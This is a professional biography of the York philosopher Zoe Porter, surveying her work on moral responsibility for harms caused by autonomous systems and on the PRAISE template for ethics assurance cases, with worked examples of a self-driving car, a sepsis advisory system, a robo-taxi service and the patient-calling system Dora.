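# Zoe Porter, philosopher in the University of York's AI assurance research: a professional biography

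## From speechwriting to the ethics of autonomous systems, up to 2020

Zoe Porter (in full Zoë Larissa Mayne Porter) is a British-based philosopher who works on the ethics of artificial intelligence. Throughout her work, she has examined who is morally responsible when a machine acting on its own hurts someone, and how people who want to use such a machine could show that using it is ethically acceptable. She took up both problems at the University of York, where many of her closest colleagues were safety engineers. She has written most of her papers with others, including engineers, lawyers and clinicians. Her main works are a doctoral thesis on responsibility for unforeseen harms, a template for ethical arguments called PRAISE, and a framework for tracing responsibility for AI.

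According to the University of York's *Project team* page, Porter was Chief Speechwriter at the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the public body that enforces equality law in Great Britain, before she became a researcher. She took her doctorate in York's Department of Philosophy under Stephen Holland and Paul Noordhof. While finishing her thesis, *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021), she was a Research Associate in the Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP). In the acknowledgements, she thanks two York computer scientists, John McDermid and Ibrahim Habli, for freeing her from that job for the six weeks before she submitted.

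The Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP) was set up to work out how to show that robots and autonomous systems are safe. It had a five-year contract from January 2018, with £10 million from the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity, and about £2 million from York, according to the *AAIP Programme Overview* (2018). McDermid, a professor of software engineering, directed it, and Habli, a specialist in safety-critical systems, co-led its research. The foundation had earlier reviewed the field and found "white spaces", aspects of robot behaviour that nobody could adequately assess. That history appears in the UK-RAS Network's *Ethical Issues for Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, a practical guide for designers and operators that Porter wrote in 2019 with McDermid, Alan Winfield, Vincent Müller and Tony Pipe.

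Engineers had a use for a philosopher because safety work depends on judging how much risk is acceptable, and to whom, which measurement alone can't settle. Standards and long practice supply most of the answer for brakes or pacemakers, but they didn't for machines that learn. The programme's list of challenges in 2018 included the question "What are appropriate criteria for acceptance?"

### Safety arguments and the responsibility gap

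Porter uses the term "autonomous system" for a machine, usually built with machine learning, that acts in the world without direct human control. Examples include a self-driving car and a care-home robot that helps residents out of their chairs and adapts its grip to each of them. In machine learning, the software derives its rules of behaviour from data, so engineers don't write them out one by one.

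An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has some required property in a stated context of use. When the property is acceptable safety, engineers call it a safety case. For an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein, the top claim might be that the pump is acceptably safe for adults on a general ward where trained nurses set it up. To support that claim, the engineer addresses each hazard in turn. For an overdose, the engineer makes the narrower claim that the pump can't exceed its programmed dose limit, and supports it with test results and an analysis of the code. A critic can then check specific parts of the argument, such as whether the list of hazards is complete, whether the tests covered a power cut, and whether the nurses on the ward are trained.

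Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing such an argument. Claims go in rectangles, strategies ("argue over each hazard") in parallelograms and evidence in circles, with context noted alongside. Arrows join the pieces so that a reader can see which evidence supports each claim.

The pump is an easy case because it does the same thing every time. A machine that learns may not, which disrupts both the safety case and the usual way of assigning blame. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias named the second problem the "responsibility gap", in which a system causes harm and no human meets the normal conditions for being morally responsible for it. Philosophers dispute whether such gaps exist, and Porter's own position changed.

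Her first published argument on the subject came in September 2018, at a workshop on AI safety engineering. She wrote it with Habli and two engineers from industry, Helen Monkhouse of the automotive firm HORIBA MIRA and John Bragg of the missile maker MBDA. The paper, *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems*, starts from a premise that goes back to Aristotle. People are morally responsible only for what they have some control over, and not for what they do under compulsion or in ignorance, unless the ignorance is careless. The paper then divides control into causal control, which is control over what a system can do, and epistemic control, which is control over how the system does it and requires understanding. Giving a self-driving car the ability to overtake is a matter of causal control, while understanding how it will use that ability is a matter of epistemic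 control.

With conventional machines, engineers have plenty of both. They draw a boundary around the system, list the ways it could be dangerous, add safety functions to match, and test. A regulator then approves the type, on the assumption that the thousandth vehicle off the line will behave like the first. That assumption fails for machines that learn, because two machines of identical design can come to behave differently as each learns from its own surroundings. Approval of the type then no longer covers the individual machine, and when one does something dangerous, it may be hard to tell a design error from a learning error. Engineers also can't easily follow how the system got from its input to its output. The paper concludes that growing autonomy prima facie (at first sight) reduces how far engineers and users are morally responsible for what the system does.

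They also noticed a trade-off in restricting a system to keep it safe. If the designers of a health system cap the amount of exercise it can recommend to patients, the cap may stop it from finding a better and even safer regime that they never thought of, so engineers who don't fully know what safe behaviour looks like can't be sure their safeguards help.

The 2018 paper presents its premise about control as an assumption. It mentions Peter Strawson's rival view, which grounds responsibility in attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, but doesn't discuss it further. The worry that individual machines will come to differ from one another also depends on their continuing to learn after sale. If a manufacturer freezes the software, a thousand cars running the same version are again copies of one approved system, though no easier to understand. And someone who releases a machine knowing that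 they can't predict its behaviour still had control over the choice to release it. The paper covers this point only briefly, but Porter's thesis, three years later, builds on it.

### Three gaps in one self-driving car

Habli, McDermid and Porter wrote the next paper, *Mind the Gaps*, with Simon Burton, then at the engineering company Bosch, Tom Lawton of Bradford Royal Infirmary, and Phillip Morgan, a York lawyer who specialises in tort, the law of civil wrongs. It appeared online in 2019 and in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2020. Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) distinguish three problems that people tend to conflate. The semantic gap is the difference between what designers intend a system to do and what they write in its specification. The responsibility gap is the one Matthias described. The liability gap arises when nobody is legally bound to compensate the victim, who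 then bears the loss. They attribute all three gaps to a complicated and unpredictable setting, a complicated and unpredictable machine, and the transfer of decisions from people to the machine.

One of their two cases is a car that drives itself through a city, with no human driver ready to take over. Nobody can specify in advance everything that will happen on a city street, and the street itself changes as people get used to robot cars. Machine learning lets the car learn from examples what no one could write down, but its judgments can be unstable. In their example, a learned vision system might put the chance that an object is a pedestrian at 83%, then at 26% one video frame later, favouring a road sign instead, when a human would see no difference. Engineers no longer have to write the full specification, but they now have to show that what the car has learned matches what they meant,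 which may be just as hard. In practice, companies reduce the problem by confining the car to mapped districts, duplicating its sensors, and having it pull over when in doubt. Each of these measures costs money or limits what the car was meant to do.

Burton and colleagues then use the same car to discuss blame, for which they set two necessary conditions. The control condition requires that the action reflect the person's intentions, and the epistemic condition requires that the person understood the action and its likely consequences. A manufacturer has trouble meeting the first if it couldn't fully state its intentions, and the second if it can't foresee what the car will do in traffic. Sometimes it also isn't clear what the car *should* do. A human driver will cross a solid white line to get round an obstacle, and a car that doesn't may cause a rear-end collision. Burton and colleagues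 prefer this sort of example to the trolley problem, the thought experiment about whether to steer a runaway vehicle away from five people and into one. They say engineers don't specify an answer to that problem, but make the car drive cautiously and brake early. The thought experiment also assumes that everything else is equal, which is never true on real streets.

Their remedy for this part of the problem is reflective equilibrium, which they take mainly from the political philosopher John Rawls. A mixed team of engineers, ethicists and perhaps lawyers, none of whom stood to gain from the outcome, would judge borderline scenarios produced by simulation. The team would test those judgements against their principles and against what is technically possible, then revise whatever needed to change until everything was consistent. The authors also caution that the method covers only harm that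 stems from the design phase, that it needs time limits, and that regulators would ideally oversee it.

The procedure is sensible, but it probably does less for responsibility than they hope. Agreeing on a view about solid white lines helps a team know what it wants from the car, but gives it no more control over a vision system that reclassifies a pedestrian as a road sign from one frame to the next. The method reduces uncertainty about intentions, whereas they attribute much of the responsibility gap to the machine.

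That leaves compensation. If a delivery firm's human driver negligently injures a cyclist, English law lets the cyclist sue both the driver and the employer, who is liable for the driver's wrong without being at fault (vicarious liability). If a machine is driving instead, the firm can't be vicariously liable, because a machine isn't a legal person and so can't commit a tort. The cyclist could try to prove that the firm itself was careless, but a firm that followed the manufacturer's guidance probably wasn't. The cyclist could also try suing the manufacturer. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 doesn't require proof of fault, but it does require a defect, and the manufacturer has a defence if the defect arose after it supplied the product. That defence is strong when the system learns or the street changes. A negligence claim is also difficult, because the cyclist must show that the manufacturer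 ought to have foreseen the danger.

This creates a perverse incentive, because a firm that replaces employees with machines sheds liability even if the machines are more dangerous. Burton and colleagues want the law to be "tech neutral", so that it favours new technology only where the technology is safer. They propose a statute that would treat the machine as if it were a person only to make its user liable for the harm it does. They reject full legal personhood, which would let machines own property and bring lawsuits.

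For cars, as the authors acknowledge, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 had already made the insurer liable. British law had therefore largely closed the liability gap for their main example, and the argument is stronger for machines outside the Act, such as other delivery systems. Still, it's the most concrete proposal in the paper. A legislature could adopt it without anyone first deciding who deserves blame, which is a good reason to keep liability and moral responsibility separate.

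### A doctor, a machine and a patient with sepsis

The other case in *Mind the Gaps* was medical, and three of its authors developed it in the *Bulletin of the World Health Organization* in February 2020. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Doctors treat the dangerous fall in blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise it, but disagree about the right balance. Researchers at Imperial College London had built the AI Clinician, an experimental system that learned from past patients' records which doses tended to keep people alive. It uses 48 features of a patient's electronic record to recommend a broad dose range for each four-hour window.

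Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, credit the system with not getting distracted and not continuing a treatment out of habit while the patient's condition changes. But it considers only the patient's present state, so it could recommend an abrupt change in a powerful drug where a doctor would move gradually. It also relies only on what someone has entered in the record. Some fluid losses can't be recorded electronically, so the system might recommend more fluid when a doctor at the bedside can see that the patient already has too much. It might also accept a strange blood result that a doctor would attribute to a faulty sample. Habli, Lawton and Porter identified these hazards by reasoning, not from observed injuries. At that point the developers had tested the system on past data, without anyone following its advice.

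Habli and colleagues challenge the view that doctors are accountable because the system only advises and they make the final decision. Doctors must either form their own opinion each time, so that the system adds little, or accept its advice blindly, which further weakens their control and understanding. This dilemma also undermines the safety case, because engineers have to assure the software together with a busy human who may or may not question it.

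The dilemma is overstated. Doctors rely every day on laboratory tests and colleagues' opinions whose workings they can't inspect, and they do so neither blindly nor by repeating the work. They know roughly how often the source is right and when to distrust it. They could come to rely on the AI Clinician in the same way, but only with good evidence about its performance on real wards, which didn't exist in 2020. This need for evidence supports the proposal by Porter and her co-authors that safety cases should change over a system's life. Doctors adapt to a system once it is in use, which can make the assumptions behind a safety case fixed before deployment wrong. The proposal therefore involves collecting data on how doctors use the system and updating the estimate of risk as the data come in.

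They are less definite about blame. They say that any assessment of who is accountable for harm to a patient should include developers and safety engineers as well as the clinician, but that none of these people robustly meets the traditional conditions of control and understanding. They conclude that "we should therefore update our conception of moral responsibility in this context", but don't say what the new conception would be. Porter was working on an answer in her thesis, which reuses some material from the 2018 workshop paper, *Mind the Gaps* and the *Bulletin* article, and which she describes as developing her position in them.

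## The 2021 thesis on responsibility for unforeseen harms

Porter builds much of her doctoral thesis around an invented accident. A woman, Jacinta, is riding to the supermarket in her self-driving car, Myrtle. To avoid a traffic jam, the car turns down a street beside a park, where sunlight through the trees casts striped shadows on the road. A small child runs out from behind parked cars, and the striped light delays the sensors. The car prompts Jacinta to take over too late for her to respond in time, and it hits and injures the child.

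Porter asks who, if anyone, is morally responsible for an injury like this, and on what grounds. She limits the question to harms that a machine causes directly and that nobody foresaw, where the lack of foresight wasn't negligent. That leaves out systems that only advise, such as the sepsis system in the 2020 *Bulletin* article. She picked unforeseen harms because they are the hardest cases for what she calls the Standard View, the common-sense position that humans, and only humans, are morally responsible for the harm autonomous systems do, and that someone is responsible for every such harm.

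Porter starts from four fairly conventional conditions for moral responsibility. The first is agential capacity, which means that the person must be the sort of being that can be responsible, as infants are not. The person must also have contributed to the outcome, though she needn't have been its main cause. The other two conditions are control and knowledge, as in Porter's earlier papers. Someone who lacks the capacity or played no part is exempt. Lack of control or knowledge only excuses a person, and the excuse fails if she caused that lack herself. Porter assumes that today's machines don't have the capacity. Jacinta, the engineers and the regulators all do, and all played a part, so the argument is about control and knowledge.

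### How much of the gap she concedes

In 2007, three years after Matthias named the responsibility gap, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that autonomous weapons create one. In his example, a robot aircraft bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He rules out the programmer and the commander because neither fully determined what the aircraft did, and he thinks it would be senseless to hold the machine accountable because it can't suffer. Porter says this overstates the problem. Sparrow gives his aircraft beliefs, values and reasons, and a machine like that would seemingly be as responsible as a human in the same role. He also grants that whoever sends the weapon into action accepts the risk of its going wrong, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody is accountable.

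Porter assesses how much control people lose using an account by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On their view, people can control an action even if they couldn't have done otherwise, so long as it comes from their own reasoning and responds to their reasons. Applied to Myrtle, this gives a mixed result. The car is on the road because of Jacinta's decision, and it drives as it does because of the engineers' decisions. But a learning system may pick up on features that no human would treat as a reason. In another of Porter's examples, a care-home robot wrenches an elderly man's shoulders because of an unusual cue from him combined with the noise of a lawnmower outside. That behaviour didn't respond to anybody's reasons. People may still have the power to step in, but Jacinta's warning came too late for that power to be much use. By stipulation, nobody foresaw the harm,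 so knowledge is missing.

Porter accepts that the sceptics are sometimes right about control and knowledge, and denies only that a responsibility gap follows. This is her main departure from the earlier papers. In 2018 she and her colleagues had taken weaker control to mean weaker responsibility, at least at first sight. In a footnote to the thesis, Porter says that she wrote the passages on control and knowledge in *Mind the Gaps* and the *Bulletin* article, and that the thesis is "a substantial development of my thinking". She also cites the *Bulletin* article as an example of the usual practice of discussing responsibility together with blame and punishment, whereas she now treats them separately.

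### Responsibility by delegation

A drunk driver who hits a child may have little control at the moment of impact, but nobody excuses him, because he chose to drink and then to drive. Philosophers call it tracing when responsibility for an outcome goes back to an earlier decision that the person made while in control. Porter extends the idea to people who act through someone or something else. A manager who asks an assistant to arrange a meeting gives up control over how the assistant does it, which is much of the point of asking. Jacinta likewise hands the driving decisions to the car. Porter thinks that because losing control is part of delegating, it can't excuse the person who delegates.

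She credits this approach to the philosophers Ezio Di Nucci and Filippo Santoni de Sio, who had already used delegation to explain how people relate to technology. Di Nucci argues that people who delegate keep overall control because they can intervene, and that this control is enough to keep them responsible. Porter thinks that in some foreseeable cases they can't intervene in any meaningful way, so their responsibility needs another basis.

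Porter bases responsibility for unforeseen harms on the relation between the one who delegates a task (the principal) and the stand-in (the proxy). The principal starts the task and authorises the proxy to take a human's place in it. Starting something wouldn't be enough by itself, since a person who organises a cricket match isn't responsible when the ball knocks a fielder unconscious. But a proxy acts in the principal's name, an idea that goes back to Thomas Hobbes. Porter concludes that the proxy's actions are as attributable to the principal as if the principal had performed them personally.

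Myrtle has several principals. The engineers "bind" the car by setting its goals, choosing its training data, testing it and confirming that it is ready. Regulators approve it for certain roads, within a level of risk they consider acceptable. Porter calls both groups high-level principals. Jacinta, who hands over the driving on the day, is the low-level principal. The car takes her place on the road, but the way it drives represents the engineers' decisions within the regulators' limits. Porter calls her view "pluralist" because it traces responsibility to more than one kind of person, whereas a monist would assign it all to one kind, such as the developers.

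All of them are responsible in the sense of attributability, a notion Porter takes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. If a harm is attributable to someone, others may fairly ask that person to justify their part in it. Whether the person also deserves blame depends on their answer.

### When the people responsible are also to blame

Porter sets a low threshold for blame. Principals meet it if they are negligent or ignore the moral side of the risk. Drawing on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, she says that an assessment of how likely and severe a harm is must also cover whether the people exposed to the risk share the benefits and can avoid the risk. But a principal who has done all this is still to blame unless delegating served a purpose good enough to justify putting others at risk. A morally neutral purpose isn't enough, so in effect principals escape blame only if their decision to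 delegate was praiseworthy.

Jacinta doesn't seem negligent in the accident. She was using the car on an approved road, and people are bad at watching a machine for long periods. But if the outing was "a vanity trip in a shiny new toy", she is partly to blame for the child's injury. If she chose the car because it was safer or polluted less, she may not be. It would count in the regulators' favour if they approved self-driving cars to cut deaths, but not if they did so to show off British technology. The engineers should have caught the problem when they analysed the hazards, because dappled sunlight is common. If this particular light was so odd that rigorous testing missed it, their responsibility depends on whether they took the moral side of the risk into account and whether they were serving a good purpose or just trying to sell as many cheap cars as possible.

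Everyone may pass these tests, in which case nobody is to blame. Porter doesn't count that as a responsibility gap, because the principals still have to answer for what happened. This is probably the most useful result of separating attributability from blame, since the injured child's parents can demand an explanation from particular people without first showing that one of them did wrong.

The purpose test is less convincing. Porter sometimes writes about the purpose a decision serves and sometimes about a person's reasons for making it, and these can differ. Suppose two neighbours own the same model of self-driving car and make the same trip to the shops, but one bought it for safety and the other for fun. Pedestrians face the same risk from both, yet if reasons are what count, only one neighbour would be to blame for an accident. A careful driver of an ordinary car who hits a child through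 no fault of her own usually escapes blame, even if she was only going out for milk. If the self-driving car is safer, it seems odd to hold its owner to a higher standard.

Porter argues in her defence that the risk is of a different kind. A machine may behave in ways nobody predicted and nobody can stop in time, and being hurt by a machine may be worse for the victim. Every car of the same type may also have the same flaw. These are good reasons to demand more of engineers and regulators, but weaker reasons to demand more of Jacinta, who relied on other people's approval of the car. Porter herself says that mainly the regulators must answer for the fairness of the risk.

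### Could a machine share the responsibility?

Human proxies sometimes share responsibility with their principals. An employee who deliberately goes beyond her instructions can't excuse herself by saying she was only following orders. Porter asks whether a machine could ever be in that position, and she sets a high standard for moral agency with what she calls the "mosquito test". A mosquito that gives a sleeping child malaria does serious harm but doesn't act immorally, so any definition of a moral agent that includes mosquitoes must be too broad. She uses the test against an influential 2004 argument by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders. They count an artificial system as a moral agent if it interacts with its surroundings, acts autonomously, adapts, and can cause good or evil, and a mosquito meets all of these criteria.

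Her own proposal is altruism. Engineers give a learning system a goal, such as a score to maximise. Suppose that Myrtle, which in this version keeps learning on the road, detects a person lying on the pavement next to a pushchair and three small children. It abandons the trip to the supermarket, stops and calls an ambulance. If nobody had trained it to do this and it had learned to by observing and dealing with people, Porter would say that it had put someone else's needs above its own goal, and so had acted for a moral reason, if only minimally.

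That would make Myrtle a moral agent, but not yet a responsible one. Small children can be kind without much control over what they do or understanding of it. To be responsible, a machine would need some of both, and Porter thinks it could gain them by adapting to its surroundings in the right way. Even then its responsibility would be marginal, a term she borrows from the philosopher David Shoemaker's work on people who are open to some kinds of moral response but not to others. We might reasonably feel grateful to such a machine, or resentful if it helped other people and ignored us. Punishment that depends on suffering would make no sense, although retraining might. Its human principals would still be responsible.

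Porter calls her view "soft" because she holds that only humans are responsible at present, but that this is a fact about current machines and could change. She claims only that a machine that could be responsible is conceivable and physically possible, and doesn't predict that anyone will build one.

Porter discusses a weak point in the altruism argument. A machine might learn to help people because helping raises its score in the long run, in which case it hasn't given up its goal. She replies that human altruism often pays off as well, and that we still call it altruism. That's fair, but we usually have other evidence about human motives, whereas the machine's behaviour is nearly all the evidence we have about it. Her answer about Jacinta's accident doesn't depend on this argument.

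### Is delegation needed, and does it ask too much?

An obvious objection is that a self-driving car is just a tool, and that we could hold the people who make and use it responsible for the harm it does. That would pick out almost the same people as Porter's account. She replies that responsibility for unforeseen harm would then simply come with the job, whereas delegation explains why the principals deserve it. Vincent Müller, one of her co-authors on the 2019 guide for designers, put a related objection to her, that we may only be automating more, not delegating to these machines. She answers that people fix in advance what a washing machine will do, but their instructions only partly determine how Myrtle will drive.

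Other writers have used delegation differently or not at all. Porter notes that Katinka Waelbers, who writes about technology and society, tends to treat delegation as a source of the responsibility problem rather than a way to solve it. *Reasons-Responsive Machine Compatibilism* (2022), a University of Manchester dissertation, also traces responsibility for what autonomous systems do, but does so by treating the systems as manipulated entities that respond to reasons.

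A harder problem for Porter is the idea that the principal is responsible *as if* she had acted personally. People who personally cause a harm they couldn't reasonably have foreseen normally have an excuse. In Porter's own example, adapted from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, someone who pumps water with no idea that it will poison the villagers isn't clearly responsible for poisoning them. If Jacinta is to be treated as if she had been driving, she should have the same excuse. Porter can answer that Jacinta, like the drunk driver, chose to give up control and knowledge. That seems right, but it bases Jacinta's responsibility on her decision to take a risk with other people's safety, and someone using a tool can make that decision too. Delegation is still a good guide to whose decisions to examine, but it's less clear that it supplies the moral grounds for responsibility by itself.

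It is also difficult to pick out the principals, because thousands of people may contribute to a car, including whoever made a faulty chip years earlier. Porter narrows the field to the people who take the final decision at each level, such as the engineers who confirm that the car is ready, and accepts that some bear more responsibility than others. She suggests that they could have a duty to put their names to these decisions and document them. She leaves out companies as such because, she argues, a company doesn't understand anything beyond what its members understand. This narrower focus makes the search manageable, but it could put the burden on an engineer who signs off a car under pressure from superiors. Porter assumes throughout that everyone decides freely, and admits that this may be optimistic.

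Porter responds to the objection that her standard is too demanding by arguing that being asked to justify a serious decision is not much of a burden. She adds that a looser standard would make it easier for people to use a machine to avoid responsibility, which other philosophers call "agency laundering". Because some of these systems could save lives, she also rejects the view that nobody should delegate to them. She writes in her conclusion that she hadn't expected the inquiry to produce "quite such bold conclusions".

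Porter suggests that her account could give a moral basis to the kind of legal liability for users that Burton, Habli and colleagues had proposed, since people who delegate without a good enough reason are to blame even when they haven't been negligent. The support is only partial, because someone with an excellent reason for delegating would not be to blame, but the victim would still need compensation.

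## Ethics assurance cases and her views on AI governance, 2021 to 2025

Porter's thesis concluded that the people behind a machine have a duty to justify what it does. From 2021 she worked with York's safety engineers on how to prepare that justification before the machine harms anyone.

Researchers have built tools that show which inputs most affected a model's output. In *Artificial intelligence explainability* (2021), McDermid, Jia, Porter and Habli matched these tools to the people who need them. A regulator deciding whether to approve a system needs to understand the model as a whole, while someone refused a mortgage needs an explanation of that one decision so they can challenge it.

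Their worked example is a pair of neural networks that predict whether an intensive-care patient is ready to come off a ventilator. The two were about equally accurate (86.5% and 87.1%), but an explanation tool called DeepLIFT revealed differences that a regulator could not have seen from the accuracy figures alone. The slightly less accurate network gave almost no weight to age, gender or ethnicity, and more to things a clinician would consider, such as how deeply the patient was breathing. The other gave more weight to age and gender.

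McDermid and colleagues warn that a model can be biased even if it gives no weight to gender. They also stress that explainability tools only describe how a model behaves. DeepLIFT, for example, can show that a model gives weight to a patient's age, but not whether it should. The people who chose the data and trained the model are responsible for that judgement.

### What PRAISE sets out to show

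PRAISE, short for principles-based ethics assurance, is a template for that kind of answer. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) adapts the safety case by replacing its main claim, that a system is acceptably safe, with the claim that using it is ethically acceptable. Porter and Habli wrote the paper with McDermid and Marten Kaas, also at York. They posted the preprint in March 2022, and the journal *AI and Ethics* accepted the paper in May 2023. In the journal version (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2023), they credit Porter with leading the writing and Kaas with the discussion of transparency. Porter and Habli also presented the idea online in the University of Edinburgh's *Governance Node Seminar*.

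The top claim is that using a particular system, for its intended purpose and in its intended context, will be ethically acceptable, meaning that nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. The standard comes from T. M. Scanlon, whose notion of attributability Porter had used in her thesis. The word "reasonably" matters because somebody will object to almost any decision. A resident who bears a danger purely for other people's convenience probably has reasonable grounds to reject the decision, but an investor who objects only because a different design would have made him richer does not.

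The claim is about the system's use because that covers everything else. People can misuse a well-designed system, and using a system well won't make it acceptable if its designers behaved unethically in building it.

Four principles from medical ethics support the claim: justice, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (not doing unjustified harm) and respect for human autonomy. Public bodies and companies published more than 80 sets of AI principles between 2014 and 2019, and Porter and colleagues found that these four covered most of their content. Justice comes first, and the other three are the basis for deciding whether the system treats people fairly. Transparency supports the whole argument.

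### A robo-taxi service, claim by claim

The paper's example is an imaginary driverless taxi service that carries passengers from a city's main railway station to places within an area five miles wide. The team making the case would first describe the vehicles, the streets, the usual traffic and the limits of the service, because the claim covers only that service in that place.

They start with benefits. McDermid, Porter and Yan Jia had already argued, in a paper for the 2022 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, that there should be some benefit in having a system at all. Passengers might get around more easily and pay less. Pedestrians might be safer and breathe cleaner air. The companies would hope for profits and the council for lower costs. For each group, the team has to establish how likely the benefit is and how much it matters to the people who would receive it. To judge likelihood,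 the team needs measurements, such as trial data on pedestrian injuries and air quality. It also has to ask people how much a benefit matters to them, since a cheaper fare may mean little to a business traveller and a great deal to someone who can't drive. The measurements have to continue after launch. Porter and colleagues quote Sven Ove Hansson's rule that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits".

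Porter and her co-authors next consider harms, going well beyond the crashes that safety engineers usually study. The vision system might be worse at detecting kinds of pedestrian who were rare in its training data. The cameras film people who never chose to ride. Local taxi drivers could lose their work, and companies further up the supply chain might exploit their workers. The team needs evidence of how likely and how severe each harm is, and that the safeguards keep working. For the vision system, that could include an audit of the training data. Porter and her co-authors don't expect the risk to reach zero. They consider driving to the shops permissible if the driver is careful, even though it puts other people at some risk.

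Autonomy here means people's ability to live by their own reasons. The argument about it covers only those closest to the taxis, such as passengers, pedestrians and other drivers. The service must not mislead them or push them into behaviour they wouldn't endorse. The taxis should also take into account what people would want them to. A lone passenger at night, for instance, might not want the car to pick up a drunken stag party. People should be able to consent or opt out, but pedestrians can hardly do either, so a trustworthy regulator may have to consent for them. People should also be able to stop or avoid a malfunctioning taxi.

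To support these claims, the team would have to ask passengers and residents during design what matters to them, and find out before launch what they need to know in order to consent. It would also have to show that people have enough time, knowledge and skill to intervene. Where they don't, the taxi must be able to stop safely by itself. Jacinta's car in the thesis would fail this requirement because it alerted her too late for her to take over.

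### Weighing one group against another

The team uses three tables to record the benefits, remaining risks and constraints on autonomy for each group. It then compares the groups, because a service can do a lot of good overall and still leave one group worse off.

Porter and colleagues take from Hansson the idea that some combinations are forbidden. No group may bear risk without any benefit, and a group that gets very little benefit for its risk must be compensated. Nor may anyone at immediate risk have their autonomy unduly constrained. If pedestrians gain almost nothing from the taxis, somebody must increase their benefit or compensate them in another way. Where no change will remove a forbidden combination, Porter and colleagues work on the assumption that the service shouldn't go ahead.

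The team also checks whether the service would entrench existing inequalities. It might if disabled passengers can't use the taxis, or if poorer residents have to go further to find affordable transport.

Specialists negotiate whatever is left with the people affected or their representatives. They use reflective equilibrium, which *Mind the Gaps* had proposed for borderline driving decisions, revising the plan until everyone can endorse it without an unpalatable compromise. Residents might agree to the taxis if the council publishes air-quality data and promises to reconsider the service should pollution exceed an agreed level. Taxi drivers might want retraining or other jobs.

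None of this works unless people can see what they are agreeing to, which requires information about the machine and about the human decisions behind it. If the taxis repeatedly failed to hand over to a human operator in certain parts of the city, investigators would want the training data and a record of why engineers changed it. Porter and her co-authors take their standard for good information from the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation, under which speakers should say enough and be truthful, relevant and clear. They leave transparency out of their core principles because it can do harm, for example when a company releases so much information that nobody notices what it is doing.

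This comparison between groups is the most distinctive and least finished part of PRAISE. The tables are supposed to list "tolerable" risks, so the team has already made much of the ethical judgement before it compares the groups. Sorting people into groups can also hide the person who loses most. Retraining may satisfy most taxi drivers but be useless to one who is two years from retirement, and that driver's objection could still be reasonable. Porter and her colleagues tell teams to look out for vulnerable subgroups but don't say how finely to divide people.

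### An AI that telephones patients

In *Ethics in conversation* (2023), Kaas, Porter and colleagues tried PRAISE for the first time on a real system, Dora, made by the company Ufonia. Dora telephones patients, talks with them about their symptoms and picks out those who need to speak to a clinician. Twelve NHS trusts, which run hospitals in England, had commissioned it, and it was most often used for check-ups after cataract surgery. In early results, Dora flagged 94% of the patients an eye doctor would have flagged and cleared 86% of those the doctor would have cleared.

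Three York researchers (Kaas, Porter and Habli) and three people from Ufonia went through the argument in four workshops. In their analysis, patients fared fairly well. Dora saves them a journey, and in an earlier study 170 patients, with an average age of 76, gave it a median score of nine out of ten. In one cataract service, the average time to follow-up had fallen from six weeks to a target of three or four, so even patients who can't use Dora might benefit from the time it frees up. But people who speak little English or have complicated needs might get worse care than others, or feel that they do.

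The clinicians' position was less clear. Handing over routine calls might spare them some drudgery, or it might leave them with only the difficult cases and wear them out faster. Trainees would also lose practice. Hospitals decide whether to use Dora, so individual clinicians have little chance to consent. They also can't easily step in once it has started on a list of patients, although much of its value comes from calling 80 people at once. Kaas and colleagues worried that frontline staff would become a "moral crumple zone", a term for people who take the blame for a system they barely control. Among other remedies, they suggested letting patients choose a human caller and having hospitals spell out who is responsible for what.

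They couldn't settle whether the constraint on clinicians was "undue". NHS staff already follow many procedures they had no say in, so by that standard Dora constrains them little more. But the same reasoning could excuse almost anything a workplace has got used to. The group also had no common scale for weighing, say, a patient being spared a journey against a trainee getting less practice. They left out environmental damage to keep the study manageable.

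These were interim results. The authors planned to bring in patient representatives and frontline clinicians but had not yet done so, a serious gap because the whole case depends on what those people could reasonably reject. Half the authors also worked for the company that sells Dora.

In the PRAISE paper, Porter and her co-authors had said that signs the template was working would include people managing to use it, issues coming up that other methods miss, and practical changes following. The workshops are decent evidence for the first of these. Kaas and colleagues think PRAISE drew attention to risks for clinicians that might otherwise have been overlooked, which is plausible, but they didn't compare it with another method. They report changes that people suggested but none that anyone made. The University of York's guidance for users, *Principles-Based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE)*, still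 uses Dora as its example of PRAISE in action.

### Box-ticking, measurement and who decides

Some critics think ethical principles are the wrong place to start. Luke Munn calls them meaningless because they are vague, isolated from what engineers do, and unenforced. Porter and colleagues reply that they define their terms, include trade-offs in the argument and leave room for detailed work such as checking datasets. On enforcement, they expect companies to find ethics harder to ignore as regulators start to use frameworks of this kind, though this depends on the regulators.

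A template can also turn into a form to fill in. Porter and her co-authors insist that PRAISE is not a checklist and that nobody should automate it, because its purpose is to support human judgement. Their intention may not prevent misuse, since the people who invented safety cases had good intentions too. PRAISE inherits two problems that Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) discuss in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. They acknowledge that safety cases can degenerate into paperwork, a danger highlighted by the review that followed the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. They also report that critics see no robust evidence that safety cases work as a way of regulating.

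Porter and colleagues describe measurement as the main practical limitation. There is no agreed way to measure lost privacy or psychological harm, and in the journal version they add that the threshold for a tolerable risk is also an open question. They say a team can write its uncertainty into the tables and take it into account in the negotiation. That is better than adding up invented numbers, but a team keen to launch could easily give the uncertain entries too little weight.

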